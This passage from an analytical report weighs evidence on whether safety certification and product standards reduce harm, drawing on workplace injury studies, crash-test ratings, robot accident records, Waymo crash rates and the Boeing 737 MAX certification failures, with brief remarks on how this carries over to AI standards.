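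In its AI drafts, the committee has mostly avoided these choices by letting providers set the limits. The company selling the hiring tool therefore decides how many suitable women the tool may wrongly reject, unless an authority later objects. A better-balanced committee wouldn't change this if it also left the decision to companies.

The Commission's review is unlikely to correct it either. The Commission checks whether a standard meets the legal requirements, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content beyond that. If the law only requires "appropriate" accuracy, a standard that sets no limit can pass. The Commission has more influence at the start, because it writes the request for the standard. It could ask the committee to standardise only how providers measure and report their results, and let legislators or the authorities decide what results are acceptable.

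## Do certified organisations and tested products have fewer accidents?

A company can use a certificate to win a contract or satisfy an authority even if nobody has checked whether certified companies hurt fewer people. For workplace safety, researchers have checked this by comparing the injury records of companies with and without certificates. The best evidence on product tests comes from cars, partly because American data on fatal crashes go back to 1975.

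### Selection and effect

*Enhancing OSH Performance* compares the injury figures that 100 large companies published. Companies certified to a workplace safety standard such as ISO 45001 reported 2.29 injuries per million hours worked, and the others reported 10.4. The paper treats the gap as evidence that certification works.

Certified companies could have fewer injuries even if certification did nothing. Careful companies may be more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would have had few injuries without it. Researchers call this selection. The effect of certification is the injuries a company avoids by working towards the certificate and keeping it. A simple comparison of averages doesn't separate this effect from selection or from differences between industries, since a bank has fewer injuries than a mine whatever certificates they hold.

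If careful contractors are the ones that apply for certification, the certificate can help a factory owner find one to install robots, even if certification doesn't change how contractors work. A regulator considering making the certificate compulsory needs evidence that certification itself improves safety, because forcing a careless contractor to apply may not make it more careful.

To estimate the effect of certification, researchers often match certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compare how they change over time. Suppose two plants both start with 5 injuries a year per 100 workers. One earns a certificate and its rate falls to 3.6, or 72% of the starting rate. The other plant's rate falls to 4.5, or 90%, perhaps because both plants bought safer machines. The estimated effect is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, a 20% reduction. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes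 any difference between the plants that stays constant. The estimate can still be wrong if, for example, a new manager at the first plant both applied for the certificate and made unrelated safety improvements.

### Studies of OHSAS 18001 and ISO 45001

Most of the research concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard from 1999 that became the basis for ISO 45001 in 2018. Both are management system standards, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, and a company can conform to them even if it has many injuries.

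Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification bodies' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They estimated that certification then reduced the number of injuries and illnesses by 20%, and the number that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

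BSI, which sells certification, reports in *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* that the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces. It calls the result conclusive, which is too strong a claim because the study could match workplaces only on what its data recorded.

A larger Danish study found no effect after certification. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones between 2010 and 2018. The risk of a severe accident at the certified workplaces was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. A Danish buyer could therefore have used the certificate as a sign of fewer severe accidents, but a regulator would have had little reason to make certification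 compulsory.

In Spain, selection seems to have worked in the opposite direction. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 companies and found that certification was more common in dangerous industries. This may be because companies in those industries are under more pressure to show that they take safety seriously. The table shows five of the twelve sectors.

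| Sector | Companies certified | Minor accidents per 1,000 employees, certified | Minor accidents per 1,000 employees, uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 45% | 105 | 186 |
| Metal industry | 42% | 102 | 120 |
| Chemical industry | 37% | 42 | 77 |
| Extraction and manufacturing | 37% | 96 | 64 |
| Public administration and education | 29% | 18 | 18 |
| All twelve sectors | 37% | 54 | 62 |

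In construction, certified companies had 44% fewer minor accidents than uncertified ones. Across all sectors the gap was only 13%, partly because many of the certified companies were in construction and metalworking. The difference was statistically significant in only three sectors, where the certified companies were also larger. Larger companies generally had slightly fewer minor accidents per employee, so size may explain some of the gap.

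In the Spanish study, the death rate was 0.59 per 1,000 employees in certified companies and 0.05 in the others. The study appears to average the rates of individual companies, so deaths at small companies can distort the result. One death at a company with ten employees is a rate of 100 per 1,000, which alone would add 0.05 to the average for the 1,898 certified companies. About ten such deaths would account for the whole gap.

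The survey may also have counted too many companies as certified. More than a third of the sample reported a certificate, but Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, give a worldwide total of only 56,251 for 2009, around the time of the survey. Some managers may have been thinking of a different kind of safety audit.

Ghahramani and Summala (2017), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001*, followed six Iranian manufacturers from 1999 to 2009. Three were certified, and only one of those improved significantly. It averaged 16 injuries a year per 100 employees before certification and 5 afterwards. However, its rate had already been falling every year before certification, and one uncertified company cut its rate from 11.7 in 2000 to 1.0 in 2009. Another certified company had only two full years of data after certification. With so few companies,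 the study could easily have missed a 20% effect.

*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compares 652 Korean manufacturing workplaces certified to the newer standard with 652 matched uncertified ones. Safety representatives at the certified workplaces gave management and workers slightly higher marks for their attention to safety. The certified workplaces averaged 0.24 injuries a year and the others 0.33, but this 27% difference was not statistically significant. The study is still weak evidence that ISO 45001 makes no difference, because the gap was larger than the American estimate and injuries were too rare in the sample to show whether the gap was real. A single survey also can't show whether certification reduced injuries or safer workplaces were more likely to get certified.

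### Canada's Certificate of Recognition

Several Canadian provinces run a programme called the Certificate of Recognition (COR), in which auditors score a company's safety management. In Alberta, certified companies can get up to 20% off their accident insurance premiums if their claims cost less than predicted.

Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, studied the programme in Ontario, matching 346 certified companies with 310 others between 2009 and 2020. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work fell 28% more in the certified companies (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%), and the rate of serious injuries fell 20% more. There was no difference for injuries that required no time off work. The gains were concentrated in construction, and the researchers warn that even those may partly reflect selection that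 their data didn't capture.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) used far more data, comparing 14,377 certified companies in Alberta with 11,338 others. Lost-time injuries fell 14% more in the certified companies, but disabling injuries fell only 3% more. Disabling injuries also include those of workers who stay at work on lighter duties. For example, a roofer who hurts his back and spends the next week answering the phone is counted as having a disabling injury but not a lost-time injury.

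An earlier report on the same programme, *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), suggests that some of the improvement came from finding lighter work for injured people. This may be good for the worker and lowers the insurance bill, but it doesn't prevent the injury.

In the 2018 report, certified companies with lower audit scores had higher injury rates, so a buyer would learn more from the score than from the certificate. This didn't hold for the simpler audit that companies with fewer than ten employees could use. Scores on that audit clustered near 100%, and neither the score nor the certificate was associated with fewer injuries.

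### Why the results differ

The American and Danish studies may disagree partly because they use different starting dates. Suppose a company spends two years preparing for its first audit and cuts its injuries by a fifth in that time. A study that starts before the preparation would show this improvement as an effect of certification, while one that starts on the day of the audit would show no effect. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that their certified workplaces may have become safer while preparing. If so, the standard did improve safety in Denmark, but before the workplaces were certified.

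Companies also seek certification for different reasons. Lo and colleagues report that Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors have asked suppliers to get certified. A supplier that needs the certificate to keep a customer may write the required procedures but change little on the factory floor. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think such symbolic adoption is one reason the relation between certification and safety was so weak in Spain. But Lo and colleagues found that safety improved after certification at 211 American manufacturers, and improved most where operations were complex and had little slack. One mistake can quickly cause others there, so better control of the process should prevent more accidents.

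The evidence is inconsistent on whether certification works in some industries and not others. Ontario's COR programme seemed to help construction companies but not companies in other industries. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026), which covered 1,680 companies in a second Ontario programme over four years, found the reverse. Lost-time injuries, excluding COVID-19 claims, fell 19% more among participating manufacturers than among similar companies outside the programme, while construction companies showed no clear gain. Differences between the programmes and the pandemic's disruption of the second may explain part of this contrast, but some of it is probably chance. Researchers who divide their data by industry, size and year will find a few large differences even if the true effect is the same everywhere.

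*Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, a review of the wider literature, also finds mixed results, citing twelve works for a positive effect of safety management standards and ten for no clear effect. The American, Danish and Alberta studies deserve the most weight because they followed many workplaces over time and didn't rely on managers' recollections. Together they provide fairly good evidence that certified workplaces are safer on average. The evidence that certification causes the difference is weaker and comes mostly from North America.

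### What a lower average says about one plant

Suppose a buyer must choose between two plants and knows only that one is certified. Certified plants have injury rates 20% lower on average. How likely is the certified plant to be the safer one?

The answer depends on how much plants differ within each group. Suppose the median uncertified plant has 3.0 injuries a year per 100 workers, the median certified plant has 2.4, and about two-thirds of the plants in each group have between half and twice their group's median rate. Those plants would range from 1.5 to 6.0 in the uncertified group and from 1.2 to 4.8 in the certified group, so the two groups would largely overlap.

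If the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, which matches this spread, the probability that a random certified plant is safer than a random uncertified one is:

P = Φ(ln(3.0 / 2.4) / (0.7 × √2)) = Φ(0.225) = 0.59

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A buyer who always picked the certified plant would choose the safer one 59% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. About 37% of certified plants would be more dangerous than the median uncertified plant. The real gap might be larger than 20%, because a buyer would benefit if safer plants were more likely to be certified, as well as from any effect of certification itself. But even a 40% gap would raise the buyer's chance of choosing the safer plant only to 70%.

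The certificate was even less informative in the Spanish data, where on its own it explained 0.1% or less of the variation in companies' accident rates.

The buyer can learn more by asking for injury records. Suppose each plant has 200 workers, and over three years the certified plant recorded 24 injuries and the uncertified plant 12, or 4 and 2 per 100 workers a year. Combining these records with the averages above gives a probability of roughly 95% that the uncertified plant is safer, if both plants recorded their injuries honestly. Ghahramani and Summala suspected that some of the Iranian companies did not, especially after certification.

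The 20% difference matters more to a company that buys from 500 plants. If it bought only from certified ones, the differences between individual plants would largely average out, and its suppliers would have about a fifth fewer injuries. But if the gap existed only because safer plants were more likely to get certified, workers at the more dangerous plants would still get hurt making goods for other buyers.

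### Crash tests and deaths on the road

A crash test examines the product itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars with dummies inside and rates the cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. No law requires a particular rating.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) added a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier, as when a car clips a tree. It did so because people were still dying in frontal crashes even though almost every car already had a good rating in an older test with a wider overlap, according to its article *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

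*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* examines whether the new rating predicted deaths in real crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal impact than drivers of poor-rated cars. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could be due to chance. Choosing a good-rated car over an acceptable one would therefore barely change a driver's risk of dying in a frontal impact.

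The benefit is smaller across all types of crash, as expected, because a stronger front corner does little for someone whose car is hit from the side. According to Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*, drivers of good-rated cars were 6% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars across all crashes. Some of this difference may come from the drivers, since the adjustments don't include speed or seat belt use, and people who look up crash ratings may drive more carefully.

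An earlier study of the older frontal test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), also found that drivers of better-rated vehicles tended to have a lower risk of death, but the pattern didn't hold equally in every group of vehicles. In the test, a car hits a fixed barrier and has to absorb only the energy from its own weight and speed, whereas a small car that collides with a heavier one may have to absorb much of the other car's energy too. IIHS therefore warns against using the frontal ratings to compare cars of different sizes in *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines*.

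IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements in response to its original front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Its researchers compared death rates for good-rated and lower-rated vehicles, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen. This method attributes the whole rise to the tests, although car makers might have made some of the same improvements anyway. IIHS was also estimating the value of its own programme.

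Even so, the results show that a test can have a large effect and later stop distinguishing between products. Few vehicles did well when IIHS introduced these tests, but almost every new model had a good rating by the time IIHS updated or dropped them. The tests had probably helped to make all new cars safer, but buyers could no longer use the ratings to choose between them.

### Lives saved by compulsory standards

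The effect of a compulsory standard is harder to measure, because every new car has to meet it and researchers have no similar new cars without it for comparison. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, therefore uses a model. Its *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019.

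Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* describes an earlier version of the model. It starts with the number of people who died and calculates how many would have died without the safety technology in their vehicles. If 800 people died in cars with a feature that cuts the risk of death by 20%, then 800 / 0.80 = 1,000 would have died without it, so the feature saved 200 lives. If the feature really cuts the risk by only 10%, the same 800 deaths imply about 89 lives saved. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on how accurately the agency estimates each feature's effectiveness.

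NHTSA bases its estimates on decades of studying these features on the road. But the journalist Christopher Jensen quotes the agency as warning that no database could supply everything needed for "exact lives saved counts". For instance, police may not record that a passenger survived because of a seat belt.

The headline figure of 860,000 deaths prevented also seems to include deaths prevented by features that car makers installed voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), which also covers light trucks, attributes 63% of the benefits, measured in money, to the standards and the rest to voluntary adoption. If deaths divide in the same way, the standards prevented about 540,000 of the 860,000. The division is uncertain, because a company may install a feature "voluntarily" when it knows that a rule is coming, or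 might have installed a required feature later without the rule.

Part of the benefit also came from drivers and passengers, because seat belts were in cars from the beginning of the period but far more people wore them by the end. Simons and colleagues count the lives this saved as a benefit of the technology, but mostly leave out the cost of the campaigns that persuaded people to wear belts. A seat belt standard only saves lives if people wear the belts, just as a light curtain in a factory only protects workers if they leave it switched on.

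These weaknesses could affect the total by hundreds of thousands, but they are unlikely to change the conclusion that the standards saved many lives. Even if the true figure were a tenth of NHTSA's estimate, it would be 86,000 lives.

### How far the evidence carries over to robots and AI

The evidence from cars supports robot standards that test for a specific physical harm. When an integrator measures how hard a robot arm presses on a device that stands in for a hand, the test resembles a crash test with a dummy. Researchers have compared crash ratings with deaths in real crashes, but they have not made a similar comparison for contact limits. To do so, they would need enough injury records that identify the robot model, the application and the edition of the standard it met.

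A crash rating also applies as long as the car's structure stays the same. IIHS applies its poor rating for the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer to all Blazers built from 1995 to 2004. But a test of a robot's neural network may no longer apply once the company retrains it.

For companies that develop AI, the studies of safety management are the closer comparison, but the incentives differ. An employer pays for its workers' injuries through lost production and insurance premiums, so it gains if ISO 45001 helps prevent them. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects a suitable applicant, the applicant suffers most of the harm, and the tool's developer may never hear about it. A management system might therefore have less effect on such harm, even in a company that follows its procedures.

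None of the studies above tested ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The standard was published in December 2023, so no company has yet held a certificate for three years, the period over which Dyreborg and colleagues followed Danish workplaces. Researchers would also have to decide what to count. They could count reports of serious incidents, but a certified company may look worse simply because its staff notice and report more problems.

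Testing the products directly would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could give the same job applications to hiring tools from certified and uncertified companies and compare how many suitable people each tool selects. That would show whether a certificate is a useful sign of a better tool. To find out whether certification improves the tools, they would have to repeat the test over several years and include companies that became certified during that time.

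## What do the accident records of robots and driverless cars show?

If robot standards prevent injuries, people who work near robots that meet the standards should get hurt less often than people who work near other robots. American researchers have collected records of robot injuries ranging from bruises to deaths, but the records lack the information needed for that comparison. The data on driverless cars are better, because companies must report the cars' crashes and one company also publishes how far its cars drive.

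### From bruises to deaths

The largest collection of robot accident records comes from Ohio, where a state fund insures about two-thirds of workers against injury. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the fund's claims for words such as "robot" and "cobot". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matches and kept 1,076. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days. Claims from six workers who could never work again made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

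Some of these injuries had causes other than a moving robot. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of them, overexertion 21%, and falls, slips and trips 11%. A light curtain can't prevent overexertion injuries, such as a back strain from lifting parts to load a machine. In 19% of the claims, the robot had no power at the time.

The study classes 76% of the claims as involving collaborative applications, but this is weak evidence that robots designed to share space with people are especially dangerous. Two reviewers assigned the class from descriptions of one to three sentences, and it included assembly, material handling and welding, which robots also do behind fences. In 55% of the claims, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage. The claims also begin in 2001, eleven years before the American robot standard gave guidelines for collaborative applications. Many of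 the robots were probably ordinary industrial arms that someone had to work near.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers more serious cases. It found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA, for example when a worker loses a finger or is admitted to hospital. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, mostly amputating fingers or fracturing bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. These injuries are far worse than the onset of pain, on which ISO bases its contact limits.

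*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in a national census of fatal injuries at work. Layne thinks the true number is higher, because the census had no separate code for robots and his search could find only deaths whose records used the right keywords. Keyword searches can also return deaths that robots didn't cause. For example, OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include a worker who died of natural causes.

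### Jams, dirty sensors and restarts

Someone was doing maintenance in at least 24 of the 41 fatal accidents. The records describe the work in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In 32 of the 41 accidents, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. Ten of the descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain, but this doesn't show how many of the workers had entered a guarded space.

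All these counts are minimums, because many descriptions are short. The descriptions mention maintenance in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. Maintenance may have become a more common cause, but Layne points out that the later descriptions contain more detail.

The main safeguard for such work is lockout, in which the worker disconnects the machine's power and puts a personal lock on the switch so that nobody else can turn it on. Layne describes several deaths in which nobody had done this. In one, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed them. In another, an injection moulding machine began its next cycle while someone was on top of the robot looking for tools.

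Lockout isn't always straightforward, because some adjustments and tests have to be done with the robot's power on. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article from the American automation industry association A3, quotes an expert who complains that people can't agree on what lockout is or when they have to use it.

A robot that stops when someone enters its enclosure can still kill them if it is restarted while they are inside, as happened in December 2024. According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A coworker who didn't know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the 18-year-old. The restart rules in ISO 13855 address this hazard, but the published account doesn't mention which standard, if any, the enclosure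 met.

To prevent severe injuries, Sanders and colleagues highlight the need for guards and for systems that can detect individual hands and feet. A sensor that detects only whole people can miss a finger already next to the gripper. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, which draws on the same injury data, lists pinching and pinning among the most common ways stationary robots hurt people.

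The missing protection includes training. Temporary agency workers accounted for 114 of the Ohio claims, 98 of them in manufacturing. Temporary workers often don't know the workplace well and receive too little safety training, so they may not know that a robot standing still can start moving again.

### Did standards reduce the number of injuries?

The number of robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years, and claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least eight days fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues note that new robot standards came out during this period and suggest that the fall is "perhaps" evidence that the standards worked. They also offer better technology as a possible explanation.

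The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts claims but has no data on how many people worked near robots. The number of claims equals the hours people spend near robots, multiplied by the injuries per hour and the share of injuries that lead to a claim. In manufacturing, claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. The table shows how different changes could produce that fall, using invented figures for everything except the number of claims.

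| Scenario | Hours near robots (millions) | Injuries per million hours | Share that lead to a claim | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10 | 8.0 | 85% | 68 |
| 2020, safer robots | 10 | 2.7 | 85% | 23 |
| 2020, fewer hours near robots | 3.4 | 8.0 | 85% | 23 |
| 2020, fewer injuries reported | 10 | 8.0 | 29% | 23 |
| 2020, some of each | 7 | 5.6 | 59% | 23 |
| 2020, twice the hours and much safer robots | 20 | 1.35 | 85% | 23 |

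If standards caused the whole fall, what actually happened would resemble the second or last row. In the third and fourth rows, standards made no difference. Ohio lost many factory jobs in these years, and the pandemic closed factories for part of 2020, so the hours people worked near robots could have fallen. But companies also bought more robots, which could have increased those hours.

Underreporting alone doesn't explain the fall in claims well. If workers had stopped claiming for small injuries, minor claims should have fallen more than serious ones, but they fell by 48%, less than serious claims did. But employers may have given injured workers lighter duties, as some seem to have done in Alberta, which would turn some serious claims into minor ones. Comparing robot claims with claims for other machines in the same factories would help, because changes in reporting and employment should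 affect both.

Layne counted 19 deaths in the first thirteen years of his study and 22 in the last thirteen. Over roughly the same period, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen, but newer standards are only one possible reason.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, and a yearly number more than twice that of OECD countries. But South Korean factories have more robots per worker than factories almost anywhere else, so their workers could have more accidents even if each robot were as safe as those in other countries.

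Even accurate figures for hours wouldn't reveal whether standards helped, because the records don't show which robots met a standard. Ohio's claims and the national records of deaths don't include the standard that the robot or cell met, and OSHA's severe injury reports have no field for it. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, which would let researchers look up the standard its manufacturer claimed to meet, but not the one the integrator followed when building the cell.

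### Waymo's crash rate

Since 2021, the American road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, but not how far the vehicles drive. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other companies publish little or nothing, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes their crash rates as impossible to know.

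IIHS has compared Waymo with human drivers. This is difficult because companies had to report even tiny scrapes, whereas people often don't call the police after a real crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that this was at least possible for 22%.

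That left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. They started with 372 driverless Waymo crashes and excluded 308. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308, or 45%. That seems unlikely, because they counted every crash they were unsure about.

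Waymo avoids much of this judgement by counting injuries and airbag deployments. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer in which any airbag deployed. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

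A distance of 271 million miles is still too short to compare deaths alone. At the national rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

### How good is the comparison?

Waymo analysed its own cars, so its choice of benchmark matters. It assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human rate to allow for this. When calculating that rate, it also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table compares Waymo's benchmark with the human rates that IIHS calculated. The last column removes the allowance for unreported crashes by multiplying the benchmark by 0.68.

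| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The two benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco. They probably differ there because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo's cars drive mostly on busier streets where people crash more. Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. With the IIHS benchmark and the same allowance for unreported crashes, they would still have 64% fewer.

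Driverless cars also sometimes travel empty, which makes injuries less likely. Of the 64 crashes IIHS counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Rates for rarer crashes were uncertain too. IIHS found that Waymos crashed with cyclists at a rate 19% higher than human drivers did, but this was based on only three crashes. Waymo, using data from over five times as many miles, reports 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

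Others object that human drivers are a poor standard to beat. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) says so in its title. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Beating the average driver therefore doesn't show that a car meets the UN regulation's benchmark of a competent and careful driver. In other tests, Waymo compares its cars with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

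These objections affect what the comparison proves, but it still measures harm directly, which is its main advantage over the robot studies. Researchers can calculate the crash rate without knowing whether Waymo's cars conform to any standard. Waymo uses the results to check the safety case it prepared before release, much as UL 4600 requires companies to monitor their claims. The comparison can't show which standard, test or design choice made the cars safer. It also combines years of driving with different software versions, so it is weaker evidence about the latest one.

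### Data that would test a robot standard

To test whether a robot standard reduces accidents, researchers would need to know how much the robots are used, comparable to the mileage Waymo publishes for its cars, and which robots meet the standard. The table shows what a factory could record for the casting cell.

| Data | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edition | The editions of ISO 10218 claimed for the robot and for the cell | A robot that meets the 2025 edition may be in a cell built to the 2011 one |
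| Assessor | Whether the manufacturer, the integrator or an outside body checked conformance | A claim that nobody else checked may be less reliable |
| Exposure | Hours people spend within the robot's reach, with maintenance counted separately | Without hours, nobody can calculate an injury rate |
| Severity | Days off work and any permanent injury | One amputation shouldn't count the same as one bruise |
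| Cause | The task, whether the robot had power, and whether each safeguard was working, switched off or missing | A standard can't prevent an accident if the factory ignored it |

Factories would also have to record the edition, assessor and hours for robots that never hurt anyone. Otherwise researchers would know how many injured workers were near conforming robots, but not how many uninjured workers were. The cell's light curtain already detects people coming in, so it could collect some of the data. A sample of factories would be enough to estimate the hours.

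The smaller the difference the new edition of a standard makes, the more injuries researchers need to detect it. Suppose half of all hours near robots are in cells built to the old edition and half in cells built to the new one. If the new edition halved the injury rate, researchers would need about 75 injuries in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it cut the rate by 20%, they would need about 640.

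Ohio had an average of 54 robot claims a year. If every claim recorded the edition of the standard, the state could detect a halving in claims in about a year and a half, but detecting a 20% reduction would take twelve years. Deaths are too rare to be useful for this, since at the rate in Layne's study, the whole United States would need almost fifty years to record 75 deaths.

Researchers would still have to account for selection, because a factory that buys new cells may also train its workers better. They could again use difference-in-differences, with factories that kept their old cells as the comparison group.

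## How can a system meet every requirement and still be unsafe?

Better accident records would show how often people get hurt near robots that meet a standard, but not why. Sometimes the standard never covered the hazard, as when a humanoid robot loses power and falls over. In other cases, the standard covered the hazard but failed to control it. The best-documented examples come from aircraft, cars and medical devices.

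### A wrong assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down when a sensor showed that it was too high relative to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights shortly after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

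NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report from the American agency that investigates transport accidents, explains how Boeing assessed this hazard. Aircraft makers rate how serious each possible failure would be, and the more serious the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would notice the nose going down and correct it straight away. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, made the same assumption in its guidance on heavy control forces, which says that "the pilot will take immediate action".

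Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would and seeing how pilots responded, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the fault also shook the captain's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to sort out several apparent problems at once. On the first flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it every time until the last few. Another crew had met the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the motor that moved the tail surface and landed safely, but the NTSB found that even they hadn't responded in the way Boeing assumed.

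Robot standards also rely on assumptions about people, such as how fast a worker approaches a light curtain and whether someone could dodge a robot.

Defenders of standards can answer that the FAA's rules were sound but the FAA applied them badly. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reviewed the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, the panel found that the FAA had followed outdated procedures and failed to apply its own rules. Reuters quotes the panel's finding that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". One FAA rule already required that crews be able to understand alerts "under all foreseeable operating conditions", including when several go off together.

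The NTSB found that the FAA let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond without telling them clearly how to account for multiple alerts. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had warned that no method existed for estimating how likely a crew was to make a mistake with a particular design. An assessor who wanted to check Boeing's assumption about pilots would have had no agreed way to do it.

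### Harm without a broken part

The MAX accidents began with a faulty sensor reading, but an accident can also happen when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, argues this in a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. One of her examples is navigation software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to the loss of the faster-accelerating Ariane 5 when engineers reused it. She thinks nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Testing doesn't reveal them, because it only compares the software with its requirements.

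Some of Leveson's evidence is weaker than it sounds. She has examined hundreds of accident reports, and writes that virtually every system involved had a risk assessment showing that the accident could not or would not happen. But companies rarely operate a system if its assessment predicts a disaster, so this would be true even if most assessments were right. To learn how often assessments are wrong, she would also have to count the systems that never had an accident. Requirements are also easy to blame after an accident, because by then anyone can write one that would have prevented it. Her main argument doesn't depend on these counts, though, and a crash in San Francisco illustrates it well.

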